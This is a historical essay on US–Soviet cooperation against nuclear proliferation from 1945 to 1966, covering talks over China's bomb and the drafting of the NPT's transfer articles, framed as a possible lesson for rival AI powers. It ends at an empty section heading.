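# US–Soviet cooperation against the spread of nuclear weapons, and whether rival AI powers could do the same

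## Two rivals and the fear of more nuclear states, 1945–1964

During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons against each other, and for much of the same period they worked together to stop other countries from building any. The spread of nuclear weapons, or of the means to make them, to states or groups that lack them is called proliferation. The best-known result of their cooperation is the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in which most of the world's states eventually renounced such weapons. Their cooperation also included export rules, private warnings about third countries and, much later, joint work to keep bomb material away from terrorists. Officials and researchers now ask whether the United States and China could cooperate similarly on artificial intelligence, and the answer depends a good deal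 on how the nuclear case went.

None of this cooperation existed in 1945. The United States had the only nuclear weapons until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first. Britain followed in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. Over those two decades each superpower gave nuclear technology to friendly countries, came to regret some of those transfers, and began to sound out the other about what to do. The boldest approaches, which concerned China, all failed.

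### Why the material is the hard part

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. By the mid-1950s the methods of producing it were fairly well known, as the historians Burr and Richelson (2000) point out in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, but a state that knew the methods was still far from having the plants to use them.

A state can get the explosive material for a bomb by enriching uranium or by making plutonium. Natural uranium contains less than one per cent of uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and bomb designers want about 90 per cent or more. The enrichment plants of the time turned uranium into a gas and pushed it through porous barriers again and again, raising the share of uranium-235 slightly with each pass. Plutonium forms in a reactor from some of the uranium in the fuel, and a chemical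 plant then separates it from the spent fuel. Either route takes several years and requires large, specialised factories that foreign aircraft or satellites may photograph.

Intelligence analysts therefore estimated when a country would have its first bomb by estimating when its factories could make the material for it. In July 1963 the State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 13–2–63, July 24* gave 1966 as the earliest date for Chinese weapon-grade uranium, and 1968 or 1969 as more likely. The day after China's first test, John McCone, the director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), gave the National Security Council an estimate for plutonium, recorded in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1964-1968, Volume XXX, China*. He said that the Americans and the French had each used about six kilograms or more in their first devices, and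 that the two reactors his analysts had found or suspected in China could make 40 to 45 kilograms a year, enough for six or seven crude weapons. The analysts had reasoned soundly from wrong facts. China's enrichment plant at Lanzhou was already running, and the Chinese device had used uranium.

Monitoring focuses on nuclear material because the material is the bottleneck. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, tries to detect the diversion of this material to weapons through accounting and inspection, known as safeguards. The operator of a reactor or fuel plant declares what it holds. Inspectors compare the operator's records with their own measurements, put seals and cameras on the stores, and check for missing material. They have no power to lock the material up. The hope is that they will notice a diversion early enough for other governments to react, and that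 the risk of detection will deter governments from trying.

### Enemies with a common danger

Scholars of rivalry usually use one of two models, which the American political scientist Robert Jervis compared in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). In the spiral model, mutual fear drives hostility. Each side arms because it is afraid, the other side sees the arms but not the fear, and reassurance can slow the escalation. In the deterrence model, conflict comes from an aggressor who reads concessions as weakness, so reassurance invites further demands. The models imply opposite policies, and choosing between them depends on the rival's intentions, which nobody can observe directly. Neither model easily accounts for a common danger, meaning a harm that both rivals would suffer and neither intends. A hard-liner in Washington who didn't trust Soviet leaders at all could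 still want them to refuse China a bomb, and could expect them to do so for their own reasons. Yet firmness toward Moscow might itself increase the danger, since one obvious way to strengthen the Western alliance in the 1950s was to help the allies with nuclear weapons. Reassurance carried a similar risk, because what reassured Moscow might frighten West Germany and give it more reason to want its own bomb.

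Both superpowers saw a danger in more countries getting nuclear weapons, even though some of those countries would be allies. William Foster, the first director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), gave the standard explanation that small countries with nuclear weapons would make the great powers more likely to be drawn into wars that might otherwise stay local. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, adds a more self-interested motive, which is that nuclear weapons equalise power and a state that has them can resist pressure from Washington or Moscow. Cameron argues that the arms control treaties of the 1960s served to contain several threats to the dominance of both capitals, and that the spread of nuclear technology was one of the main ones.

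### Giving the technology away

The first and most ambitious attempt to deal with the problem came in June 1946, when Bernard Baruch, the US delegate to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed that an international authority own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mining onward. States that cheated would face punishment that no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its own bombs only once the controls were working. Within days, Andrei Gromyko replied for the Soviet Union that states should ban and destroy the weapons first and settle the controls afterwards.

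The two sides disagreed over whether inspection or disarmament should come first because the order determined who would bear the risk in the meantime. Baruch's plan would have sent inspectors into the Soviet Union while the Americans still had a monopoly, and Soviet physicists would have had to stop three years before they had their own bomb. Gromyko's would have required the Americans to disarm with only a promise in return. The commission approved Baruch's plan at the end of December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then failed in the Security Council, and each side could see its suspicions as confirmed.

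For some years afterwards, both governments kept the technology to themselves. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 forbade transferring weapons to other countries, and Moscow followed the same rule without a statute. In *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT*, a Russian account of the later treaty talks, Selezneva traces the cooperation that followed to these two unilateral policies and dates their decline to the end of the 1950s.

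The loosening began with civilian technology. In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower presented his Atoms for Peace proposal to the UN General Assembly, under which the nuclear powers would give part of their fissile material to an international agency for use in medicine, farming and electricity generation. Congress relaxed the law the next year, and the United States began to supply research reactors, fuel and training to dozens of countries. The Soviet Union ran a similar programme for friendly countries. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, had objected in 1954 that power reactors would spread the material for bombs around the world, and he was right about the physics. The resulting bargain created the IAEA, with both superpowers as founding members. Its two jobs, promoting nuclear energy and policing it, are in tension. In the agency's early years the Soviet delegates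 tended to side with India against strict safeguards. They changed their position around 1963, after the Soviet Union had had an unhappy experience of its own.

That experience was with China, where Mao Zedong decided to build a bomb in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands in the Taiwan Strait. Soviet specialists helped train his scientists and supplied equipment, including a small heavy-water research reactor in Beijing that McCone recognised as identical to one he had visited in Moscow. In October 1957 Khrushchev's government went much further. In a secret accord on defence technology, it promised China a sample atomic bomb and the accompanying technical data, which no nuclear power had ever promised to a country without the bomb.

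The Soviet Union never delivered the sample bomb it had promised China. Burr and Richelson date the collapse of the arrangement to June 1959, when Moscow had also supplied none of the key components for a planned plutonium complex. According to the Chinese government, which published its account in August 1963, Moscow explained that handing over a bomb might upset its test-ban talks with the Americans and the British in Geneva. Moscow surely had other reasons too. Mao had spoken lightly of nuclear war in front of Soviet leaders, and in 1958 he had shelled the offshore islands again without properly consulting them. But if the Chinese account is accurate, the Soviet Union had already put an understanding with its enemy ahead of a promise to its largest ally. In 1960 it called its advisers home, and Chinese engineers finished the work alone.

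From 1954 the United States stationed nuclear bombs in Western Europe to offset the larger Soviet armies there. Under what NATO now calls nuclear sharing, allies owned the aircraft or missiles and trained to use them, while American officers kept custody of the warheads until war. Selezneva describes the "dual key" system for Britain's missiles, in which the Royal Air Force could turn on the missile and the US Air Force could arm the warhead. After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, Europeans began to doubt that an American president would risk American cities to defend theirs. US planners responded with more sharing, going as far as proposing a NATO fleet with multinational crews, the Multilateral Force (MLF).

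All this made Soviet officials worry about West Germany. Franz Josef Strauss, the West German defence minister, called nuclear weapons the decisive criterion of sovereignty, which is unlikely to have reassured a country that Germany had invaded less than twenty years before. The Soviet Union allowed its own allies no access to nuclear weapons and wanted the United States to do the same with its allies. So by about 1960 each superpower badly wanted to keep a particular country from getting the bomb, and its rival was partly responsible for that country.

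### Forecasts, a resolution and a test ban

The forecasts of the time were alarming. In a television debate in October 1960, John F. Kennedy, then a candidate, spoke of ten, fifteen or twenty nations having a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964. As president, he told reporters on 21 March 1963 that he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and fifteen or twenty by 1975. According to Cameron, Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, listed West Germany and up to seven others as potential nuclear states in the near term: China, India, Japan, Australia, South Africa, Sweden and Israel. In 1964 ACDA was still warning of ten and then possibly twenty nuclear states, in a passage quoted in the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008). Three days after China's test, officials told the leaders of Congress that half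 a dozen countries could move quickly to build a nuclear device, at a cost of about $120 million, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1964).

Far fewer countries built nuclear weapons than these forecasts predicted. The forecasters counted countries that could build a bomb and might have a motive. This was reasonable, since some officials in both Sweden and Australia wanted the option. But the forecasters had no way to estimate how many of these governments would decide against building a bomb, or what might persuade them not to.

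The first diplomatic response came from Ireland, a small neutral country whose foreign minister, Frank Aiken, began pressing the UN in 1958 to call for an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. The Soviet bloc abstained on his 1959 draft because it seemed to permit American nuclear sharing, and the United States abstained on the 1960 draft. On 4 December 1961 the General Assembly adopted without dissent a version usually known as the Irish Resolution. It asked for a treaty under which nuclear states would not give others control of their weapons or the information needed to make them, and states without nuclear weapons would not make them or acquire control of them.

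The resolution's meaning depended on the word "control". An American could say that the United States kept control of every warhead in Europe and so already complied, while a Soviet diplomat could say that any West German involvement in the use of nuclear weapons was a breach. The resolution was not binding and did not settle which reading was right. Still, it gave the two governments wording they had both voted for, and the non-proliferation treaty later adopted its basic structure.

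Progress on testing came sooner. The argument was that a country that could not test its design could not be sure it worked, and American officials increasingly hoped a test ban would slow the spread of nuclear weapons. The superpowers had already tried an informal halt, which began in 1958 and lasted almost three years, until Moscow resumed testing in September 1961. McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, a study for the research organisation CNA, blames its collapse on technical doubts about verification, domestic pressure to resume, and each side's wish to look better than the other in public. He concludes from this and two other cases that such cooperation lasts when neither side sees a relative gain at stake, when leaders take a long view, and when cheating is hard to hide.

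The talks of July 1963 bear out the last of these conditions. Averell Harriman, a State Department veteran who had been ambassador to Moscow under Stalin, led the American delegation to Moscow, and Lord Hailsham led the British. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, opened by refusing even a single inspection on Soviet soil. He compared American assurances about spying to a cat's promise to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone. The Americans doubted they could tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake without inspectors, so underground tests stayed legal. Tests in the air, in space and under water could be detected without inspectors, and within two weeks the three governments agreed on a treaty banning them.

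The Limited Test Ban Treaty helped restrain proliferation in two ways. First, it made a weapons programme harder for any state that signed. Harriman overstated this effect when he told Khrushchev that no country could acquire a nuclear capability without testing in the atmosphere. The simpler kind of uranium bomb needs no test, and the United States dropped an untested one on Hiroshima. Second, the treaty helped restrain West Germany in particular. Cameron, following the historian Marc Trachtenberg, describes a tacit link between Bonn's signature and West Berlin's safety. The Soviet Union would leave West Berlin in peace, and West Germany would stay without nuclear weapons under a firmer American guarantee. China refused to sign. Its envoy in Warsaw came close to describing the motive behind the treaty when he told his American counterpart on 7 August that the nuclear powers could use it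 to consolidate their monopoly (State Department, *Telegram From the Embassy in Poland to the Department of State*, 1963).

### Harriman in Moscow, July 1963

Kennedy wanted the Moscow talks to produce Soviet help in stopping China from building a bomb, as well as a signed agreement. An adviser recalled that Kennedy thought a Chinese test was likely to be the worst event of the decade. He had tried to interest Khrushchev in the problem as early as the Vienna summit of June 1961, without success. By January 1963 Harriman was arguing that Washington and Moscow together might compel China to stop, according to the National Security Archive (2001). The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) reports that Pentagon planners doubted that using force without Soviet cooperation would permanently keep China from getting the bomb.

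Kennedy and his advisers talked remarkably loosely about attacking China's nuclear sites. Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, wrote in his diary on 21 June 1963 that a White House meeting about the test ban had touched on an "accidental drop" on the sites. Government editors later cut the passage from the published record, and Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) restored it. In an interview a year after the meeting, quoted by Burr and Richelson, Foster recalled that Kennedy would muse aloud about an anonymous aeroplane, perhaps American, perhaps Soviet, taking out the Chinese plants. Foster also thought that Kennedy would have given up the MLF to get Soviet help. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, insisted in 1988 that it had all been talk. Burr and Richelson found contingency plans for air attacks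 and a good deal of work on sabotage, so it went further than Bundy said, though contingency plans don't prove that anyone intended to attack.

*Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* is Harriman's own report of his first session with Khrushchev, on 15 July. Harriman raised China three times. He first brought up the further spread of nuclear weapons and then asked about the People's Republic. Khrushchev looked around the table, asked where China was, and suggested that Harriman go to Peking if he could get a visa. Near the end of the meeting, Harriman said that he seriously wished to discuss what would happen when China exploded its bomb. Khrushchev replied that exploding a device was different from producing weapons, that the cost was enormous, and that only the two superpowers had so far built up real stocks. He said the balance of forces would not change. When Harriman observed that the Soviet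 press itself seemed worried about Chinese views on nuclear war, Khrushchev conceded a difference of opinion and said that the Chinese comrades would come round. He then joked that Harriman was trying to get him expelled from the party, since people would say that a capitalist was supporting his views.

Kennedy was not satisfied. He cabled Harriman to press the question in private and ask Khrushchev how Chinese nuclear development might be limited or prevented, and whether he would take Soviet action or accept American action to do so. Historians disagree about what "action" meant. Gordon Chang, who first documented the episode, and later Burr and Richelson, think Kennedy had in mind a joint move that might be military if necessary. Lawrence Freedman thinks the president had nothing specific in mind. The wording fits both readings, but people around Kennedy had been discussing air strikes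 for months, so someone in the White House very likely saw that accepting American action could mean accepting a military attack.

A few days later, in *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, Harriman proposed to play down further talk of a non-dissemination agreement. Khrushchev and Gromyko had dismissed the subject several times, and if he pursued it they would probably bring up the MLF and the American weapons in Europe, where he would have to retreat. He would keep raising China, though so far he had done so "without anything to show for it". He also had a theory, which he called too nebulous to act on, that Khrushchev wanted a test ban because a treaty signed by nearly every country would leave China alone against the opinion of the poorer nations whose favour it was seeking. Yuri Zhukov, the foreign editor of *Pravda*, had more or less told him so when he spoke of getting "all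 130 countries" to join.

If Harriman's theory was right, Khrushchev was already acting against the Chinese bomb by means he could defend to other communists. He had cut off technical help and was arranging a treaty that would make each Chinese test look like an offence against humanity. American analysts soon came to believe that the two powers shared an interest in stopping the bomb. *Soviet Attitude Toward Chinese Communist Acquisition Of A Nuclear-Weapons Capability*, a State Department intelligence memorandum of 11 September (Hughes, 1963), found the Soviet leadership clearly opposed to it. But plotting with an American envoy against a socialist state would have been politically dangerous for Khrushchev. The Soviet Union still had a treaty of alliance with China, and he was competing with Mao for the loyalty of communist parties everywhere. Mao's central charge was that Khrushchev had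 sold out to the imperialists, and a joint strike, or even a leaked conversation about one, would have proved it. Khrushchev's joke about expulsion from the party probably reflected this danger.

### Bundy and Dobrynin, September 1964

A year later, satellite photographs showed a test tower at Lop Nur, in China's far west, and the question of whether to strike had become urgent. By then, Robert Johnson of the State Department's planning staff had concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would barely change the military balance and would probably serve to deter attack. He advised against striking China's nuclear plants except in response to major Chinese aggression.

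Johnson's chief opponent was Henry Rowen of the Defense Department, and the two met over a planning lunch on 17 September 1964. Rowen asked the group to look fifteen years ahead, since the Soviet Union had taken that long to get from its first test to its present strength. He thought a limited conventional attack could destroy the two key installations, perhaps secretly, and delay China's program by two to five years. He also thought Soviet leaders would approve privately, even if they had to protest publicly. Johnson answered that an attack would achieve only a delay, that repeating it two or three times would be very difficult, and that countries such as Israel had their own reasons for wanting a bomb, whatever happened in China. Others worried that bombing a reactor would set a precedent for Egypt to bomb Israel's. Harriman wanted serious talks with Moscow right after the November election.

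President Lyndon Johnson's most senior advisers had settled the matter two days earlier. According to Bundy's memorandum of 15 September, which Burr published with a commentary in *The United States, China, and the Bomb*, they ruled out an unprovoked American attack for the time being, preferring to let a Chinese test go ahead. They were willing to consider acting jointly with the Soviet Union, from a shared warning to Beijing up to cooperation in preventive military action, and they wanted Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, to explore this privately with Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador. Burr reads the record as unclear on whether Rusk did so.

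Bundy gave Dobrynin a two-and-a-half-hour lunch on 25 September, and his own note of it is in the State Department's China volume. He told the ambassador that the United States was ready for "private and serious talk" about Chinese nuclear weapons if Moscow had any interest. He also argued that a Chinese bomb would be real dissemination and that the MLF was not. Dobrynin did not reply directly, but he let Bundy understand that his government already took the Chinese capability for granted, that the capability had no importance against either the Soviet Union or the United States, and that its psychological effect in Asia did not trouble Moscow. He admitted that the split with Beijing was deep and blamed it on Mao's megalomania, but he expected harmony to return in the long run. He also mentioned, gently, that the Soviet treaty with China was still in force.

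The approach failed partly because of the offer itself. Bundy asked for Soviet help against China, which Washington feared, while denying that West Germany, which Moscow feared, was a problem at all. He had nothing to offer in return because Johnson and Rusk were still committed to the MLF. The Soviets were also under little pressure to cooperate, since Dobrynin's assessment of the military danger was close to the one Robert Johnson had been urging on the US government. With an election weeks away, no one in the White House wanted an incident, and the risk of one had already stopped a spy flight over Lop Nur.

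The Soviet ambassador, Dobrynin, would not discuss stopping his ally's bomb, but he did share when he expected a test. Earlier that month, over another lunch, he had told Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, that the Chinese would "get off a test at any time". The CIA still estimated then that the test would come after the end of the year. China tested on 16 October. The first reports reached the White House during a meeting that the president had called to discuss Khrushchev's fall from power.

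### The Soviet approach, August 1969

Five years later a Soviet diplomat raised the question with the United States. In March 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops fought over an island in the Ussuri river, and more clashes followed along the border that summer. On 18 August Boris Davydov, a second secretary at the Soviet embassy in Washington, had lunch with William Stearman of the State Department's intelligence bureau. Davydov asked him directly what the United States would do if the Soviet Union attacked and destroyed China's nuclear installations. When Stearman asked whether he was serious, Davydov said he was. He said an attack would remove the Chinese nuclear threat for decades and might discredit Mao enough for his opponents to take over. He also asked what Washington would do if Beijing requested help. Stearman told him that the United States would view an attack with concern and would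 want to keep out of any such war.

It is still uncertain whether Davydov was speaking for his government. He was a junior diplomat, and Secretary of State William Rogers told President Richard Nixon in September that a strike was less likely than not and that the approach looked like a probe. But other capitals were receiving similar hints, which may have been meant partly for Beijing, where leaders might agree to negotiate if they feared an attack.

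The Americans gave no encouragement. Four days before the lunch, Nixon had told his National Security Council that the United States could not afford to see China smashed, which surprised several of those present. On 5 September Elliot Richardson, the under secretary of state, said publicly that the United States would be deeply concerned if the Sino-Soviet quarrel turned into a massive breach of the peace. Later that month Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, warned Nixon that the Soviet government might be trying to create the impression of American consent, and urged him to dispel it.

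By 1969 the American and Soviet positions of 1963 had almost exactly reversed. In 1963 the Americans had regarded China as the more reckless of their two communist enemies, while Khrushchev had an alliance with China to protect. By 1969 that alliance existed only on paper, and Nixon had begun to see China as a counterweight to the Soviet Union. The military case for a strike had also weakened. China had no bomb in 1963, but it had tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967, and Soviet planners could not be certain of destroying everything. On 11 September 1969 Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, met Zhou Enlai, his Chinese counterpart, at Beijing airport, and border talks opened in October. Kissinger visited Beijing less than two years later.

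## The bargain over West Germany, 1964–1966

While American officials sought Soviet help in stopping the Chinese bomb, Soviet officials wanted the United States to help keep nuclear weapons from West Germany. They wanted a treaty that closed every West German route to the weapons, including a share in weapons owned jointly by NATO members. President Johnson's government also wanted a treaty, but it was offering its allies such a share through the proposed Multilateral Force, and West Germany was the keenest to accept. The dispute blocked a treaty until December 1966, when American and Soviet negotiators settled the two short articles that became Articles I and II of the NPT.

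### A fleet with mixed crews

Christian Herter, Eisenhower's last secretary of state, proposed the MLF to NATO ministers in Paris in December 1960. In the first version, according to Selezneva, the United States would have given the alliance five submarines armed with Polaris missiles. By 1963 the plan called for 25 surface ships with 200 missiles, and each ship would have had sailors from several countries so that no single government could seize it.

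The allies would have shared the cost, the crews and the ownership, but not the power to fire. Coded switches known as permissive action links would have locked the weapons, and only the US president could have released the codes. Under some of the voting schemes NATO discussed, other members would also have had a veto, but none could have launched a missile against American wishes. But American officials had implied more than once that a fully united Europe might some day get the right to fire without American consent.

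The fleet's supporters saw it as a way to prevent proliferation. Most of them worked in the State Department, where colleagues called them the Theologians. Their leaders were George Ball, the under secretary, and Walt Rostow, the head of policy planning. They hoped the fleet would help unite Europe, and they argued that West Germany would have less reason to want its own bomb if its allies treated it as a full partner. Defense Department officials thought the extra missiles were redundant. The political argument also had a problem. If Germans cared about status, a share in the fleet without the power to fire its missiles might satisfy them for a while, but it might just as easily remind them of what they lacked.

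Soviet officials expected the second outcome. They objected that West German sailors would work beside the missiles and learn how to handle them, and the presence of American and British sailors did little to reassure them. Khrushchev may have minded less than his diplomats. The historian Hal Brands, whom McDonnell cites, argues that Khrushchev softened his opposition in 1963 and that Gromyko never told the Americans. If so, the chance of a compromise soon passed, because the men who removed Khrushchev in October 1964 declared a NATO nuclear force incompatible with any non-proliferation agreement.

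### The Gilpatric Committee and the end of the MLF

The Chinese test came two days after Khrushchev's fall. American planners had been worrying for months about what other countries would do next. According to the State Department's *Draft Position Paper* of August 1964, at least three or four more states could already decide to build nuclear weapons and be confident of succeeding. On 25 November Johnson asked a committee of outsiders under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy secretary of defence, to study how to stop the spread.

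The government hadn't yet decided that it wanted to stop the spread in every case. The Committee on Nuclear Proliferation, as Gilpatric's group was formally called, reported a "significant diversity of views" among officials about whether prevention was feasible and what sacrifices it would require, and its own members had disagreed at the start. Rusk, the most senior doubter, had told colleagues that November that he could imagine circumstances in which an Indian or Japanese bomb would be useful against China, and he questioned whether the United States should always have to be the one to respond to Chinese nuclear weapons. McNamara doubted that either country could build a force good enough to deter China. The Theologians objected that putting a treaty ahead of the MLF might push West Germany toward the decision everyone feared, to build its own nuclear weapons.

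The committee was unanimous by the time it met Johnson on 21 January 1965. It held that preventing further spread was clearly in the American interest, and that even partial success would be worth the sacrifice. It wanted strong pressure on West Germany, France, India, Japan, Israel, Egypt and Sweden to join a treaty. It also advised the president not to let non-proliferation wait for any decision about an Atlantic nuclear force, the question that mattered most in Moscow. The report stayed secret. In a memorandum quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting, Bundy told Johnson that there would be no public discussion because Rusk had "real doubts". Johnson did not formally endorse the findings until June.

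By then he had quietly lost interest in the fleet. He later explained his earlier support by saying, "I thought Kennedy was for it, and it was mine to carry on." Kennedy's chief of naval operations remembered Kennedy embracing it only as something to offer the allies if they wanted it, and few did. France lobbied against the fleet and threatened to leave NATO. In December 1964, Britain proposed a rival Atlantic Nuclear Force made up of national contingents. Hearings in early 1966 on Senator John Pastore's non-proliferation resolution showed that the members of Congress who oversaw atomic energy were very unlikely to change the law to let the United States transfer warheads to a joint force.

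The administration never quite announced that it had abandoned the MLF, because nobody wanted to tell the West Germans. It needed something to replace the fleet, and in May 1965 McNamara suggested a committee in which allied defence ministers would discuss nuclear plans with the Americans. The McNamara Committee, as Soviet diplomats called it, first met in November and grew into NATO's Nuclear Planning Group. McNamara hoped that ministers who understood what a nuclear war would do to Europe would spend more on conventional forces and stop asking for a fleet. Also in November, Bundy reported to Johnson that the Germans no longer really expected American support for one.

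### The two drafts of 1965

Meanwhile, the United States had presented a draft treaty to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva, a negotiating body of Western, communist and non-aligned states that the two countries co-chaired. The Soviet Union submitted its own draft to the UN General Assembly the following month.

Under the American draft of 17 August 1965, nuclear states would not transfer weapons "into the national control of any non-nuclear State", either directly or through a military alliance. They would also avoid any other step that increased the total number of states and organisations with "independent power to use nuclear weapons". The word "national" allowed the MLF, because a missile on a NATO ship would not be under the national control of West Germany or any other single member. The second clause also allowed the fleet as long as the Americans kept their veto,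 because it would then have no independent power to fire. The clause would even allow a European force without an American veto if Britain or France handed over its whole arsenal, because the total would stay the same.

The Soviet draft of 24 September closed both gaps. It banned giving ownership or control of nuclear weapons to "States or groups of States not possessing nuclear weapons", and denied such states any right "to participate in the ownership, control or use" of the weapons. It also forbade giving the weapons, or control over their placement and use, to soldiers of non-nuclear countries, even if those soldiers served under an alliance's command.

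The words "groups of States" in the Soviet draft would have been enough to ban the fleet. "Participate in ... use" threatened the nuclear sharing that NATO had practised for years, and arguably also covered ministers sitting on McNamara's committee. The Soviets were therefore right that the American draft would allow a whole fleet with hundreds of missiles, and the Americans were right that the Soviet draft would dismantle existing defences. George Bunn, the chief lawyer at ACDA, told Soviet diplomats that consultation and two-key weapons were "sacrosanct".

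Johnson tried to settle the definition of proliferation in a letter to Kosygin early in 1966. He wrote that it happened when a non-nuclear nation got its own nuclear force, or became able or entitled to fire nuclear weapons "without the explicit concurrent decision of an existing nuclear nation". The fleet would not count as proliferation under that definition, because the United States would keep a veto over firing its weapons. But the definition also showed Moscow that Johnson cared most about keeping the veto, which he could do without the fleet.

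### Hints and soundings

Moscow had shown a sign of flexibility in October 1965, when Dobrynin told Rusk that plans for a NATO nuclear force were the main obstacle to an agreement, and that business-like talks could begin if Washington really wanted to prevent "further spread". McDonnell reads the phrase as a hint that Moscow might accept NATO's existing arrangements. Rusk saw no change in the Soviet position, and one American analyst complained that Dobrynin had only added to the uncertainty. Gromyko added to that uncertainty in December, when he attacked McNamara's new committee for giving the Germans access on a "political plane". The Soviet position was clearer by June 1966, when Dobrynin indicated to Foster, the ACDA director, that his government was not worried about the American weapons already in Germany, or about fuller consultation among the allies.

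Foster had already proposed a way out in May, when he recommended to Rusk a formula that "neither expressly permits nor prohibits" a joint NATO force. The account of the next steps comes mainly from *Russia And Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* (Timerbaev 1999), by Roland Timerbaev, a Soviet diplomat who took part in the talks and later searched the archives of both countries. Timerbaev presents Rusk as the one who changed, and borrows Seaborg's remark that from mid-1966 the secretary of state stopped being part of the problem and became part of the solution. In June Rusk had officials draft simpler articles that took account of the Soviet wish to deny non-nuclear states physical access to the weapons.

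Foster's deputy, Adrian Fisher, tried out one of these texts on Alexei Roshchin, the new Soviet representative in Geneva, on 28 July and 8 August. Neither man's opinion would bind his government. The text banned transfer to any non-nuclear government but did not mention groups of governments. If Roshchin asked about the omission, Fisher was to say only that he wanted simple wording that would avoid old difficulties. Roshchin did ask, and he called the text a step toward the Soviet position but said it could not be a basis for negotiation unless it mentioned groups of governments.

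Foster told Rusk on 30 August that no treaty was possible unless it covered transfers through groups of states. He thought such a treaty could still allow McNamara's committee and the two-key weapons, over which the United States kept a veto. Rostow, now Johnson's national security adviser, had until then been one of the fleet's leading supporters. On 2 September he suggested asking whether Moscow would sign if the United States promised never to give up its veto, whatever form a European force might take. He thought the allies could be persuaded.

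According to Timerbaev, Gromyko's foreign ministry had warned the party leadership that ten countries could soon begin to make nuclear weapons. It considered West Germany the most dangerous of the ten, which also included Czechoslovakia, a Soviet ally. The ministry advised that McNamara's committee need not block a treaty. It expected China to present the treaty as proof of Soviet collusion with Washington, but judged this acceptable. Three years earlier, the same accusation had helped to keep Khrushchev from discussing China with Harriman at all.

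### Rusk and Gromyko in New York

Gromyko met Rusk on 22 September 1966, during the UN General Assembly, and both governments' records of the conversation survive. The American record is the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1966). The Soviet record, *The Issue of Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1966), is in the Wilson Center Digital Archive. It comes from a collection that the Russian foreign ministry published for the treaty's fiftieth anniversary, so its editors had some interest in showing the two powers at their most cooperative, but it matches the American record on most points. Rusk said that some countries were, as it were, seven months pregnant. He also said that India's wish to keep the right to peaceful nuclear explosions amounted to wanting the ability to make bombs. Both men thought that other governments were demanding more in return for signing.

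The American and Soviet records differ on the most important question, which was whether a treaty would ban "indirect" transfer, by which Gromyko meant transfer through an alliance. In the American record, Rusk gives "an unqualified yes", provided he had understood the question correctly. The Soviet note-taker wrote that Rusk had still not fully answered, and Gromyko asked again. In the Soviet version, Rusk said that he didn't know either whether plans for a NATO fleet still existed. He complained that too much theology had grown up around words like "access", and remarked that the United States could hardly give the Soviet Union a seat and a veto in NATO. Then, according to the Soviet record alone, he asked to go off the record and said that his country and its allies had their reasons for never letting West Germany fire nuclear weapons, whatever Moscow wanted. An off-the-record remark would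 naturally be missing from the American account, and Rusk said much the same on the record two days later, when he reminded Gromyko that the French, the Belgians, the Dutch and the Greeks also remembered the war.

At that second meeting, on 24 September, Gromyko objected to the wording that American experts had offered since the first. It banned the transfer of nuclear weapons to non-nuclear countries, directly or through alliances, but he said this would only stop such countries from getting weapons of their own. The alliance itself could still receive weapons and hold them collectively. Rusk replied that the American promise never to hand over weapons, know-how or the right to fire covered 99 per cent of the problem and that the rest was perhaps a misunderstanding, but Gromyko's remaining objection was to the fleet.

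### "Any recipient whatsoever"

The two ministers assigned the drafting to a small working group under Foster and Roshchin that included Bunn and Timerbaev. It met mostly in Foster's room at the Waldorf-Astoria and worked almost entirely in English, which the Soviet side accepted to save time.

Within days the group had a text that banned the transfer of nuclear weapons to a non-nuclear state "directly or indirectly, either individually or collectively with other members of a military alliance". Fisher and Leonard Meeker, the State Department's legal adviser, urged Rusk on 30 September to accept it. They argued that it broke no existing agreement with an ally and did not prevent a future federal Europe from being a nuclear power. Officials who dealt with Germany objected, as did those who wanted to keep some form of the fleet possible. Johnson discussed the text with his advisers at Camp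 David on 1 and 2 October and turned it down. Eugene Rostow, a State Department official and Walt's brother, recalled him laying down two principles. The first was that there would be no transfer of weapons, which American law and opinion forbade anyway. The second was that he would not rule out some collective arrangement later, or let the Germans down more than he had to.

Gromyko met Johnson and Rusk in Washington on 10 October and listed three transfers of warheads that the treaty had to forbid: to non-nuclear states, to alliances of nuclear and non-nuclear states, and to alliances of non-nuclear states alone. He also made two concessions, according to notes of the guidance Rusk gave his officials a week later (National Security Archive, 1966). He agreed that in a war "all bets are off" and the treaty would not restrain anyone, and he dropped his objection to consultation like that in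 the McNamara Committee.

The negotiators still had to forbid a transfer to NATO without mentioning alliances, since Johnson could not be seen signing a clause aimed at his own. Foster offered a ban on transfer to a state "individually" or through its membership of an alliance. Roshchin's side noticed that "collectively" had been dropped and refused. The Soviet counter-proposals named groups of states, and the Americans refused those. The two sides settled on a ban on nuclear states transferring weapons to any "recipient whatsoever", a phrase that Timerbaev, relying on Bunn's testimony, credits to Meeker. An alliance is a recipient, so the phrase covered the MLF without naming NATO. Seaborg said that the wording forbade the MLF without poking the Germans in the nose. By early December both delegations were recommending the text to their governments, and it went into the treaty unchanged.

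### What the two articles forbid

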